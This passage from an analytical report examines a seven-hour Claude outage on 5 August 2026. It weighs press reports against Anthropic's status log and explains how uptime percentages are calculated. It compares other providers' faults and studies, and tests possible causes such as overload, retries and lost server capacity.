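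Fischer added the Brazilian count and some description of the symptoms. People had trouble getting into Claude and sending messages, on the website and in the app, and the fault also affected software connected through the API. Anthropic's posts about the outage mention only elevated errors on requests to named models.

In Turkey, Haberler's *Claude çöktü mü, Claude AI problem mi var 5 Ağustos Çarşamba?* (2026) reported that more people were searching for whether Claude was down, though its summary gave no figure. It also said that slowdowns and errors "can" occur from time to time, which reads more like a general remark about Claude than an observation from that day. Reports of slowness from that day would be useful because a slow reply doesn't register as an error.

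Together the two articles suggest that users in at least two countries noticed the problem, a detail the status log does not cover. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) calls the outage global, but an AI wrote that summary and misdated the event to 5 June.

McNeal's article added almost nothing to the official account except the word "outage". The list of models, the start time, the fix and the later recovery all come from the status page, and the article gives no count of user reports. The word is fair, but McNeal's use of it isn't independent evidence of severity. The article's times come from Anthropic, so they aren't independent evidence of the outage's length either.

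Hindustan Times' *Is Claude down?* (2026) used stronger language, calling the event a "major outage" in a picture caption that also mentioned complaints spiking on Downdetector. The newspaper probably meant the phrase in its everyday sense, not as Anthropic's label for the worst faults. Its headline described Anthropic as "working on a fix", but the article came out at 15:31 UTC, 57 minutes after the company had closed its last entry for the day.

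## What the uptime figures show

On 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported that claude.ai had an uptime of 99.36% over the previous 90 days, which amounts to 13.8 hours of downtime. The outage of 5 August lasted about half that long, but the total probably doesn't include it, because Anthropic's status page doesn't count degraded performance as downtime.

| Component | 10 June | 26 August | 4 September | Downtime counted on 26 August |
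|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.36% | 99.4% | 13.8 h |
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 99.5% | 11.7 h |
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% | 99.44% | 13.4 h |
| Claude Cowork | 99.49% | 99.47% | 99.43% | 11.4 h |
| Claude Console | 99.33% | 99.87% | Not given | 2.8 h |
| Claude for Government | 99.92% | 100% | Not given | None |

The June figures come from an earlier copy of Anthropic's status page, and the September figures, the newest available, come from Notebookcheck. In the 90 days to late April, API uptime was even lower, at around 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls that level of uptime substandard for business use.

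Each figure covers a moving window, so changes over short periods can be misleading. Claude.ai's uptime rose between 26 August and 4 September even though several models failed for almost three hours on 3 September. Over the same days, a bad stretch at the end of May and the start of June dropped out of the window. The outage of 5 August dropped out in early November, so later figures don't reflect it.

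### How Statuspage counts a fault

Anthropic's page runs on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian. The software turns the labels that staff give each component into a percentage, using a rule set out in Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*:

uptime = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ total minutes

Companies that use Statuspage can't change the 0.3. The formula leaves out degraded performance, so a component could be degraded for a whole quarter and still show 100% uptime.

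Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations* confirms that an incident's grade follows from these labels. The "minor" grade of 5 August is therefore fairly good evidence that no component had anything worse than degraded performance that day. It isn't conclusive, because companies can edit their downtime history. Atlassian offers this for honest corrections, such as when someone forgot to close an incident, but it also tells customers that the status page can serve as "a sales tool".

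Atlassian leaves out degraded performance, reasoning that things are "just running slow". That doesn't fit 5 August well, because Anthropic reported errors, not slowness. Atlassian's definition of a partial outage, which affects only some of a component's users, seems closer to what happened. But Anthropic never published the error rate, and if only one request in a hundred failed, few engineers would call it even a partial outage.

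### What 5 August would add

The next table shows how counting the main incident's 7 hours 9 minutes under each label would change the uptime figures of 26 August, assuming those figures include no downtime for 5 August.

| Label | Minutes counted | claude.ai | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | 0 | 99.36% | 99.46% |
| Partial outage | 129 | 99.26% | 99.36% |
| Major outage | 429 | 99.03% | 99.13% |

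A tenth of a percentage point of uptime over a quarter is more than two hours. If the partial outage on 5 August had been counted in full, it would have added half as much downtime to claude.ai as all the other faults of the quarter combined.

The label affects the daily coloured bars on the status page even more. Statuspage turns a bar fully red once a day has an hour of counted downtime. The bar for 5 August would have been fully red if the incident was labelled a partial outage, but should have been green if it was labelled degraded performance, the same colour as a day with no incidents.

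None of the three labels measures how many requests failed. If a share *f* of requests failed throughout and traffic was steady, the loss would equal a full outage of *f* × 429 minutes. At 10%, the error rate Anthropic gave for 16 June, that is 43 minutes, and claude.ai's uptime figure would drop to 99.33%. The partial-outage rule would be accurate only if 30% of requests had failed. The loss on 5 August was therefore more than zero, but it may well have been less than the 129 minutes that rule gives.

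Even the 429 minutes may overstate the disruption for some users, because models don't all recover at the same time. According to the recovery times Anthropic published for each model during a fault on 5 June, Opus 4.6 was back after 17 minutes, while Opus 4.5 took 2 hours 21 minutes. Errors can also be concentrated in part of a fault. Anthropic reported that most errors in the 16 July fault, which lasted almost four hours, fell in the first hour.

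### Comparison with OpenAI and Google

According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over the 90 days to 4 September. That is just under eight hours of downtime, compared with 13 for claude.ai. The gap between the APIs was much wider, with 1.3 hours of downtime for OpenAI's (99.94% uptime) and 10.8 hours for Anthropic's. Google lists Gemini faults on its Workspace dashboard, but no comparable percentage seems to be available.

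OpenAI was probably more reliable over that period, though the size of the API gap is doubtful. OpenAI groups 12 components under "APIs", while Anthropic's API is a single component. If OpenAI's figure is an average, a fault in one of the 12 would hardly change it. OpenAI (2026) warns that its figures combine all tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

OpenAI's uptime figures also leave out some faults. On 3 September it logged a two-hour incident of elevated errors that affected four components of Codex, its coding agent. The next day, Codex's listed uptime was still 100%. Status-page software from incident.io also counts degraded performance as "up", according to the company's guide *Status Pages*. Comparisons of uptime therefore depend partly on how readily each company's staff declare an outage.

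### The fault of 24 August

The later fault most similar to the 5 August outage came 19 days after it. It affected three of the same models, also at night California time, and Anthropic documented it better.

| | 5 August | 24 August |
|---|---|---|
| Errors began (UTC) | Not stated | 04:50 |
| First post | 07:05 | 05:06 |
| Anthropic reports finding the cause | 07:05 | 05:27 |
| First report of a fix or recovery | 13:08 | 07:47 |
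| Errors ended | Not stated | 07:36 |
| Entry closed | 14:14 | 08:30 |
| Time open | 7 h 9 min | 3 h 24 min |
| Grade | Minor | Major |
| Downtime counted, judging by the grade | None | About 1 h |

The 24 August fault was less than half as long as the 5 August fault, but it reduced Anthropic's recorded uptime by about an hour, if staff kept the components at partial outage until they closed the entry. The 5 August fault didn't reduce it at all. This difference could be right if far more requests failed on 24 August, but user reports don't suggest that. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) shows an hourly peak of 76 reports, slightly below the 5 August peak, though most of the later fault fell outside European working hours, which may have lowered the count.

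A change in labelling is another possible explanation. Anthropic graded model faults inconsistently until 19 August. From 20 August to 6 October, it graded all eight logged incidents of elevated errors on its models as major, according to the lists of Pulsetic and Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). One of the eight was an 18-minute fault on Sonnet 5 alone. At the start of August, NoCrash had listed similar faults on that model as "smaller". Eight major grades in a row suggest that staff had become stricter, though the later faults may have been worse. If they had become stricter, the outage of 5 August would probably have counted as a partial outage if it had happened a month later.

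Logins to claude.ai also failed twice later on 24 August, for six minutes and then for eight. Anthropic posted about each failure only after it had ended.

### Other faults from July to November

The table below lists some of the larger or better documented faults of the period. "Impact" is how long Anthropic said users were affected, and "entry" is the time from the first post to the last, which tends to be longer.

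| Date | What failed | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Several models | 3 h 45 min | Impact |
| 26 July | Opus 5 | 1 h 27 min | Entry |
| 27 July | Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 57 min | Entry |
| 5 August | Four models | 7 h 9 min | Entry |
| 18 August | Several models, then Opus 5 | 2 h 12 min | Impact |
| 24 August | Several models | 2 h 46 min | Impact |
| 3 September | Several models | 2 h 57 min | Entry |
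| 22 September | Mythos, Fable and Opus 5 | 1 h 20 min | Impact |
| 29 September | All main products | 59 min | Impact |
| 13 November | claude.ai, API, Claude Code and others | 2 h 29 min | Entry |
| 16 November | Sonnet 5.5 and other models | 1 h 13 min | Impact |
| 23 November | All current models | 1 h 18 min | Tracker |

The outage of 5 August is by far the longest, but a short fault can do more harm. According to Pingoru, Anthropic warned on 29 September that some messages sent during the fault might not have been saved.

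Anthropic didn't list its small model, Haiku, among those affected on 5 August, but Haiku had problems on other days. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 both had elevated errors on 27 July, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5* (2026), and Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, was among the models affected on 23 November. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that a fix came within 18 minutes of the first post and that it took another hour for everything to look normal.

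The press and Anthropic again used different terms on 13 November. *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (McNeal, 2026) called it an outage, while Anthropic called it degraded performance. Microsoft also had an outage at the time, but Anthropic didn't link it to the wider Claude fault.

### Fewer faults, but not shorter ones

Three copies of Anthropic's status page, from June, August and November, cover 15 days each, so they are directly comparable. The last covers 3 to 17 November (Anthropic, 2026). The middle columns leave out side issues, such as those with billing, connectors and the status page itself.

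| Period | All entries | Entries on models, logins or main products | Median time open | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May–10 June | 27 | Up to 24 | 49 min | 5 h 45 min |
| 12–26 August | 15 | 12 | 84 min | 4 h 17 min |
| 3–17 November | 9 | 5 | 75 min | 2 h 29 min |

The number of main faults roughly halved between June and August, and then halved again. Fourteen of the June entries have no record of what failed, so the first count is an upper limit. The typical fault seems to have lasted longer in August than in June, although medians of 12 and 5 entries can vary a lot by chance. The main entries were open for a combined 28 hours in the first period, 18 in the second and 6 in the third, mostly because there were fewer of them.

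The main entry of 5 August was open longer than any of these 41 entries. The outage happened while faults were becoming less common, but it was unusually long for any of the three periods.

Pingoru's monthly counts show the same decline, from 54 incidents in July to 26 in August and 13 in September, with another 13 in the first 25 days of October. Its list omits the main faults of 24 August and 3 September, so the September figure is slightly low. The number of incidents in OpenAI's log also fell in August, from 36 to 19, according to Notebookcheck.

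Pingoru's monthly totals of incident hours are much less useful. It counted 112 hours in September with an Anthropic incident open, more than in August, but 99 of those came from a Windows update that stopped Cowork from running commands on users' computers. In October, 149 of 165 hours came from trouble with usage data on the Console. For claude.ai alone, Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) gives 63 hours in July, 30 in August and 11 in September, which averages 1.2 to 1.4 hours per incident in each month. The two entries for 5 August together span seven and a half hours, about a quarter of claude.ai's August total.

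Counts of incidents since the start of the year vary too much to establish how many came before the one on 5 August. Pingoru reports 265 Anthropic incidents on one copy of its page, though the monthly figures beside that total add up to only 244. Another copy reports 166 "outages" since 18 March. StatusGator's *Claude Outage History* (2026) had counted 96 by the spring. Trackers differ in what they include and when they began recording.

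### Chu and colleagues' study of three providers

Academic studies can put the length of the outage in context. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collects everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had posted about faults up to the end of August 2024. The data consist of 365 incident reports from OpenAI, 141 from Anthropic and 36 from Character.AI, and the outage minutes for eight services.

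The paper separates incidents, which are reports on the status page, from outages, which are measured in minutes taken from the page's daily history. By this method, 5 August would probably count as an incident with no outage.

Chu and colleagues measured how long each incident took to resolve, from its first post to its last. The median was 0.93 hours for Claude's chat service and 0.77 hours for its API. ChatGPT's median was longer, at 1.32 hours, but it failed less often. Anthropic resolved 83% of its incidents within three hours and 91% within ten. The outage of 5 August lasted 7.15 hours, more than seven times the chat median, and would rank among the slowest 17% of Anthropic's incidents in the study's data.

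The delay on 5 August was in the repair, which took just over six hours from "identified" to "monitoring", compared with an average of 1.72 hours for the chat service. The final check before closing the incident took 66 minutes, about half the average of 2.05 hours. The averages cover only reports that include the relevant stages, and many don't.

Anthropic's incidents clustered on weekdays, and incidents at all three companies peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Chu and colleagues linked the weekday pattern to people using these services for work. The outage of 5 August fit that pattern, falling on a Wednesday, but it began outside the peak hours, just after midnight in California. It was morning in Europe, where work use may have been heavy enough by 2026 to make the hour less surprising.

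They also found that Anthropic's products tended to fail together. On 96% of the days when the API had an outage, the chat service had one too. The API had an outage on 83% of the days when the chat service did, compared with 49% for OpenAI's API and ChatGPT. Almost three quarters of Anthropic's incidents affected all three products it then listed. The joint failure of Claude.ai and the API on 5 August fits this pattern, which is a modest reason to think that Claude Code was affected too, even though IsDown's copy of the log doesn't list it.

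The study also reports that from July 2023 to August 2024, claude.ai averaged 99.84% uptime and the API 99.92%, with the same 30% discount for partial outages. For claude.ai, that is 2.3 minutes of counted downtime a day, compared with 9.2 minutes a day in the 90 days to 26 August 2026. Downtime on the company's own measure was therefore about four times higher in the later period, when Claude served far more people and offered many more models. A change in how strictly outages were labelled could account for part of the difference.

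All of this depends on what the companies chose to post, and they posted little about causes. Anthropic published post-mortems for 2 of its 141 incidents, so the lack of one for 5 August was typical.

### Later studies and independent measurements

No published study is known to have independently measured the Claude API on 5 August. Three later studies use other kinds of data, and each includes information that a status page does not.

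*Beyond Capability Benchmarks* (Zhang, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used more than 33,000 support cases filed with Google Cloud over 26 months, covering seven families of models, including Claude. The researchers reduced the cases for each model and month to 75 numbers, such as the mix of fault types and the time to a first reply, then trained a program to place models with similar problems close together. It predicted which faults a model would have better than averaging models of the same family did. The method couldn't pick out the 5 August outage, because it combines a whole month of cases and the fault lasted only seven hours. About 84% of the cases were requests for higher usage quotas, so a count of support cases is a poor measure of outages.

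*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured freely downloadable models that several companies host, which excludes Claude. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of over a million calls, while others with less traffic were slow on almost 5%. The threshold for "slow" isn't public, so outsiders can't check these rates. Speed varied by model as well as by host, and the study concludes that quality should be measured for each combination of model and host. Anthropic instead publishes a single uptime figure for "Claude API", which on 5 August combined Opus 5, which was failing, with Haiku 4.5, which was apparently working.

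The same study found hosts that reported success while sending back an error message, another kind of failure that status codes miss.

Companies' internal records are more informative than either of these. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's records and found that the time needed to bring a fault under control differed markedly between language-model services and other cloud services. Anthropic would have similar records for 5 August.

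### What Anthropic promised its customers

Most API customers had no promise of uptime. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the standard tier, the default, as having "best-effort availability". That document covers only the API, but there seems to be no public uptime commitment for Pro or Max subscribers either.

A higher level called Priority Tier "targets" 99.5% uptime. Its customers reserved tokens per minute on a particular model for one to twelve months, and Anthropic handled their requests ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic had stopped selling new commitments by the autumn of 2026. The tier excluded Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so of the four models that failed on 5 August it could have covered only Fable 5. These details come from an edition of the guide later than August, and the terms on the day may have been slightly different.

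A target of 99.5% allows 3.7 hours of downtime in a 31-day month. The outage on 5 August would have used almost twice that allowance if it were counted in full, 2.1 hours if it were counted as a partial outage, and none if it were counted as degraded performance. The guide doesn't specify which method applies or what period the target covers. It doesn't mention refunds or credits for a missed target, so the 99.5% looks more like a statement of intent than a guarantee.

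Large customers may have negotiated stronger terms in private contracts. No Anthropic enterprise agreement with uptime credits appears to be public, so it is unknown whether anyone received money back for the 5 August outage. Any compensation for customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have depended on those companies' terms.

Anthropic's published uptime percentage would be weak evidence for a compensation claim. Klein (2022), of Atlassian's support team, told a customer that the uptime display wasn't built for contracts and advised using separate monitoring software. An API customer making a claim for 5 August would have needed its own record of failed requests.

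## What engineering evidence says about the cause

Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly why Claude failed on 5 August. It announced in its first post that it had found the cause, but didn't name it in any later post. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History*, a copy of the log that runs to 1 October, shows no post-mortem for either of the day's entries. The explanations below are therefore unconfirmed, and we can only test them against the timeline and the list of failing models.

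A late explanation is unlikely, because the short post-mortems Anthropic attached to several entries in early 2026 came soon after it closed the entries. The one in *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) appeared 26 minutes after the entry was closed. For two longer faults, the post-mortems followed after 87 minutes in January and 50 minutes in March.

Even the claim to have found the cause should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) records that staff posted "identified" at 08:45 UTC on 14 January, began rolling out a fix at 09:34, and had returned to "identified" by 10:16, so either the diagnosis or the fix had been wrong. On 5 August, Anthropic wrote only that it had found the "cause". The term "root cause" comes from the AI-written summary in IsDown's copy of the late Opus 5 entry. An engineer could identify a server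 shortage as the cause of an outage without knowing the root cause, which is whatever led to the shortage.

Pingoru's copy lists Claude Code and Claude Cowork as affected, alongside claude.ai and the API, so the fault reached every main product that uses the models. It also confirms that the first post left out Sonnet 5. McNeal's article, published at 13:58 UTC, includes that model, so Anthropic added it at some point in the intervening seven hours. Sonnet 5 may have been failing all along without anyone noticing. If it started failing later, the fault was spreading, which would make causes that spread easily more likely.

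### Why delay grows near full load

Overload is an obvious possible cause of any fault in a popular service, and the simplest queueing model shows why it can happen suddenly.

Take one server that handles one request at a time and needs *S* seconds for each on average. If λ requests arrive per second, the server is busy for a share ρ = λ*S* of the time, and ρ is its load. A new request finds *N* others in the system on average. It waits for all of them and then for its own turn, so its total time is

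*T* = (*N* + 1) × *S*

The average number of requests in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one spends there, a rule known as Little's law. So *N* = λ*T*, and substituting gives *T* = ρ*T* + *S*, or

*T* = *S* ÷ (1 − ρ)

At 80% load a request takes 5 times as long as on an idle server, and at 95% it takes 20 times as long. Demand has to rise by less than a fifth to get from one to the other. Above 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts. (The derivation assumes that requests arrive at random and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, under which a half-finished request has as much work left, on average, as a new one.)

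Anthropic runs many servers, which changes the numbers a lot. When servers share one queue, a new request waits only if all of them are busy. The next table uses the standard formula for a shared queue to give the time per request as a multiple of *S*.

| Load | One server | 100 servers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.9 |

A large pool of servers hardly slows down until it is almost full. It can therefore run efficiently at loads that would severely slow a single machine, but operators get less warning before it overloads. In a pool of 100 servers at 95% load, losing 6 overloads the rest.

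### What batching changes

Accelerator chips process requests in batches, computing one token for every request in the batch at each step. The chip spends much of each step reading the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory, which it has to do only once per step no matter how many requests are in the batch.

Suppose a step takes *a* + *bn* milliseconds for a batch of *n* requests, where *a* is a fixed time and *b* is the small extra time each request adds. If users need λ tokens per millisecond in total, the batch settles at the size where output matches demand, *n* = λ(*a* + *bn*). Solving for *n* gives a step time of *a* ÷ (1 − λ*b*). This is the queue formula again, with λ*b* as the load, but users get every reply more slowly instead of waiting in line.

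Memory usually limits the batch size before the delay becomes extreme, because each conversation takes up space on the chip. With made-up figures of *a* = 20, *b* = 0.1 and room for 200 requests, a full batch takes 40 milliseconds per step, about twice the minimum. The 201st request has to wait, or the service refuses it with a 529 error. A batched service can therefore seem only slow until shortly before it starts refusing requests. Reports of slow replies early on 5 August would be decent evidence of overload, but the press coverage includes nothing specific.

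The number of requests is also a poor measure of load on these chips. An agent several hours into a job needs much more memory than a short chat, so a shift from chats to agents can fill the same chips with fewer requests.

### How retries add load

Programs that retry failed requests make a shortage worse. If a share *p* of attempts fails and a client may retry up to *r* times, each request costs on average

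1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ʳ attempts

If half of all attempts fail and each request can be retried twice, each request produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts on average. Claude's servers would receive 75% more traffic when they were least able to handle it.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but in an overload the extra attempts raise *p*. Suppose demand *D* exceeds capacity *C* and refusing a request uses no server capacity. The servers then complete *C* requests, so *D*(1 − *p*ʳ⁺¹) = *C*. The results for demand 10% above capacity are as follows.

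| Retries allowed | Attempts that fail | Requests that never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |
| 10 | 80% | 9% |

Anthropic's development kit retries a failed request twice by default, and Claude Code retries up to ten times, so real traffic would contain a mixture. In this model, retries change which users get through but not how many, because the servers were already at capacity. Retries also make an error rate very hard to interpret. For the same shortage, a service that counts attempts could report 80%, while one that counts users could report 9%.

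Failed attempts use up server time, especially when a reply breaks off halfway and the client starts again from the beginning. This leaves less capacity for requests that succeed, so the overload can continue after the surge that caused it has passed. Engineers call this a metastable failure. They usually recover by turning traffic away and letting it back in slowly, which can take a long time even when everyone understands the problem.

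### Anthropic's supply of compute in mid-2026

Anthropic was short of computing power for much of the year. In April it told Fortune (2026) that compute was a constraint across the industry. In early May, Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the company had been struggling to meet developers' needs and had responded with "aggressive rate caps".

A deal with SpaceX eased the strain on Anthropic's computing capacity. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the company took all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. But in the same announcement Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, stopped lowering them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API limits for Opus models, so heavier use was likely to absorb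 part of the new capacity. Most of the other capacity was further off. Anthropic expected nearly a gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026, and its 5-gigawatt deal with Google and Broadcom would not start delivering until 2027.

The shortage continued after the summer. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, puts Anthropic's spending on short-term compute at $5.0 billion in one quarter. Anthropic buys this costlier capacity when demand exceeds its long-term supply.

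The capacity available to customers also depends on how Anthropic divides its chips between serving them and other work. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In principle, Anthropic could have moved chips from research to customers if capacity ran short, but a chip in the middle of a training run, or one set up for different software, isn't available immediately.

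The fault of 21 January is an example of an allocation problem. Anthropic had assigned too little compute to Sonnet 4.5, so some API requests to that model failed or ran slowly from about 14:00 UTC. Staff posted about the problem at 14:44, found the cause by 15:01 and had added enough servers by 15:26. The remedy took 25 minutes, compared with six hours on 5 August. Anthropic promised better monitoring to notice such shortages earlier.

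This history makes overload plausible on any day of 2026, which weakens it as an explanation for this particular outage. The shortage lasted from at least April to October, but Anthropic logged hardly any faults as long as this one in that time, so something must have been different on 5 August.

### The release of Opus 5

Opus 5 was the newest part of the system. It had been released twelve days earlier and was already the default for Max subscribers, who are among Anthropic's heaviest users. It also took the biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, so heavy use of Fable 5 could now add to the load on Opus 5.

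The new model, Opus 5, had trouble from the start. Pingoru's copy of the log shows faults on it on 26 July and twice on 27 July, followed by errors across all models on 29 July. An AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across all models* (2026) mentions "capacity constraint errors" on 29 July, but none of the Anthropic posts beneath it mentions capacity. The detail may come from user reports or may be fabricated. One Anthropic post from that evening refers to "elevated requests", as does another in the entry for 24 August. This is more likely a slip for "elevated errors on requests", the company's usual phrase, than a reference to a surge in demand.

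A rush to try the new model would explain the first few days after launch better than it explains 5 August. Launch interest normally fades, but Opus 5 failed again on 17, 18 and 19 August and on 22 September. Lasting popularity could account for these later failures, though Opus 5 may have needed less computing per task than the model it replaced. One early customer quoted in the launch announcement found that it used about a seventh as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 on a trading benchmark, and another measured 26% fewer tokens on legal work. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so typical savings were probably smaller.

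The models that failed alongside Opus 5 varied between incidents. On 27 July and 19 August it was Haiku 4.5, and on 5 August it was Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. On 17 August Anthropic first reported errors on Opus 5 alone, and 29 minutes later it announced that Opus 5 was working and Sonnet 5 was "degraded". A single broken part that Opus 5 always shares with the same models wouldn't produce this pattern, but shifting loads might. If users of a failing model switch to another, or if engineers move servers to it from another, the second model can run short of capacity as the first recovers. Sonnet 5's late addition to the 5 August list would fit that explanation, but several unrelated bugs could also account for it.

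### Does overload fit the hours of 5 August?

Demand for Claude follows the working day, so overloads should too. Excluding login faults, the log that Pingoru copied has 19 entries for model errors between 26 July and 22 September. Almost two thirds of them (12) began in the six hours between 11:00 and 17:00 UTC, when Europe's afternoon overlaps with the American morning. Those hours are 4 a.m. to 10 a.m. in California, when Anthropic's engineers probably release relatively few updates, so busy servers are a better explanation than bad updates. The log omits some faults, including the main one of 24 August, but adding a few wouldn't remove the pattern.

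Anthropic reported the Opus 5 errors of 5 August at 13:51 UTC, well inside the busy period, but the main fault began before 07:05, when Europe was starting work and most of North America was asleep. More significantly, Anthropic deployed its fix for the main fault at 13:08, just as New York's working day began and a shortage caused by demand alone should have been getting worse.

This is the best evidence that a simple surge didn't cause the main fault. It isn't decisive, because Anthropic could have spent the six hours finding extra servers and brought them online in time for the American morning. The length of the repair is also weak evidence against a surge. The January shortage took minutes to fix, but The CODEW's *Cloud Computing Watch* (2026), a technology blog, reports that GitHub, where programmers store code, attributed an eight-hour outage to capacity.

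Stronger tests need data that Anthropic holds. Besides the split between 500 and 529 errors, the company could check whether the error rate stayed level between 07:00 and 13:00 while traffic rose, or whether the models recovered without extra servers or a drop in requests. Either finding would be strong evidence against overload.

The 529 errors of 24 August are limited evidence about the cause. TNW pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said overload was behind the wider fault. The code appears when demand jumps, or when demand is normal but, for example, a third of the servers are unavailable. If a screenshot of a 529 from 5 August emerged, it would rule out some software bugs but wouldn't show whether there were too many requests or too few servers.

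### Faults that took servers away

Lost server capacity comes up often in the post-mortems. On 14 January, a software update reduced Anthropic's capacity for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. After the first fix failed, staff posted four more status updates before a second fix at 13:31 UTC. Anthropic undid the software update, restored the lost capacity and promised safeguards against a repeat. It put the disruption at about four hours, although almost five passed between the first status update and the lasting fix.

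This is a reasonable match for 5 August, when staff identified a cause within minutes, two families of model failed together, and the repair still took hours. The January case partly explains why undoing an update could take that long. Staff can know that servers are missing without knowing which change removed them, and the restored servers then have to load very large models before they can answer anyone.

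OpenAI had a larger outage of the same kind on 10 June 2025. According to its post-mortem, a routine operating system update on its accelerator servers cut many of them off from the network. Those servers were intact but unreachable, so the rest had to carry all the traffic, and ChatGPT and the API returned more errors than usual. The disruption lasted more than ten hours. A server that has lost its network connection can't receive instructions over that network, so engineers have to use slower methods to recover large numbers of machines. Such a recovery would easily explain why the repair took six hours when Anthropic had already found the cause.

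The closest match is Anthropic's own fault of 26–27 March. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026) covers the first part, which began at 21:56 UTC and involved what Anthropic called "a low rate of errors". Anthropic closed that entry after 2 hours 53 minutes. Errors returned in the morning, and Pingoru's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) covers the second entry, which was open for almost ten hours. Anthropic added Sonnet 4.6 to it after more than four hours. Sonnet 4.6 recovered within the hour, but Opus 4.6 took until 13:40. In its post-mortem, Anthropic attributed the fault to a slowdown in its internal network that disrupted communication between parts of the serving system. Staff ended the fault by moving the work to healthy machines.

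A slow network does more harm to a large language model than to most software because the chips working on a request exchange results many times for every token, and all of them wait for the slowest connection. Some requests then time out while others succeed, which produces the partial, intermittent failure that Anthropic tends to call degraded performance. The repair is slow because engineers have no faulty update to undo and must instead find healthy machines, copy the models to them and redirect the traffic. Compute was scarce that year, so there may not have been many spare machines.

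The March entry also puts a figure on "elevated" errors, which is rare. At 13:34 UTC Anthropic's staff wrote that errors on Opus 4.6 had fallen to around 0.4%, which they called "still high". A failure rate of about one in 250 is therefore enough for the company to keep an entry open. Part of the seven hours on 5 August could have been similar, with engineers working on a problem that most chat users no longer noticed.

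### Three faults at the same hour

The two longer post-mortem cases from early 2026 have something else in common with 5 August. The times below are for California.

| Fault | First post | Recovery or lasting fix | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 00:34 | 05:31 | A deployment reduced capacity |
| 27 March | 23:59 the night before | 06:40 | Slow internal network |
| 5 August | 00:05 | 06:08 | None |

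In all three incidents, Anthropic first posted around midnight and had the problem under control between 5:30 and 6:45. On 27 March it also went just over four hours without posting an update, compared with almost four hours on 5 August.

Outages caused by bad updates and by network faults occurred during almost the same hours, so similar timing does not show that the causes were alike. The timing may depend more on Anthropic's staffing than on its servers. If fewer engineers work overnight, faults that begin at midnight will tend to last until morning whatever their cause. A six-hour repair is therefore weaker evidence of a difficult fault than it would be if the errors had begun at noon.

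European traffic could also explain the starting times. Midnight in California is the start of the European working day, when traffic climbs quickly. A system that has lost some of its servers unnoticed can cope through the quiet hours and then fail as Europeans log on. The March fault behaved this way, fading in the Californian evening before the errors returned six hours later. If the same thing happened on 5 August, the trigger could have come hours before anyone saw an error. Three cases are too few to establish the pattern, especially since the January and March faults are in the table because Anthropic happened to explain them.

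### Faults that stop everything, or nothing

Some post-mortems describe mechanisms that fit the 5 August outage badly. The best known covers OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024. OpenAI had installed a new monitoring service across its clusters, large groups of servers managed together by software called Kubernetes. Every server began sending resource-intensive queries to its cluster's control system, which failed under the load in the biggest clusters. OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster, where there were too few queries to cause harm.

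Servers look up each other's addresses in a directory that depended on the control system, and they store recent answers for a few minutes. These stored addresses hid the damage for about twenty minutes, while the installation continued elsewhere. Then ChatGPT, the API and the video service Sora all failed. The repair was slow because engineers needed the control system to remove the monitoring service that had knocked it out. They shrank clusters, blocked some of the queries and added control servers until they could get back in, and the services recovered after more than four hours. OpenAI promised to install changes gradually and create an emergency way into its control systems.

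A lockout like that could stretch a repair to six hours, even if engineers knew the cause from the start. But it would normally stop most models and products completely. On 5 August, Anthropic did not list Haiku 4.5 as affected and described the problem as "degraded performance". A milder fault of this type, confined to the clusters that ran the four models, remains possible.

At the other extreme, some faults let every request succeed but make the answers bad. Anthropic published a post-mortem on three of these in September 2025. *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025), a discussion thread about it, lists them as a routing bug, an output corruption bug and a bug in choosing tokens on one type of chip.

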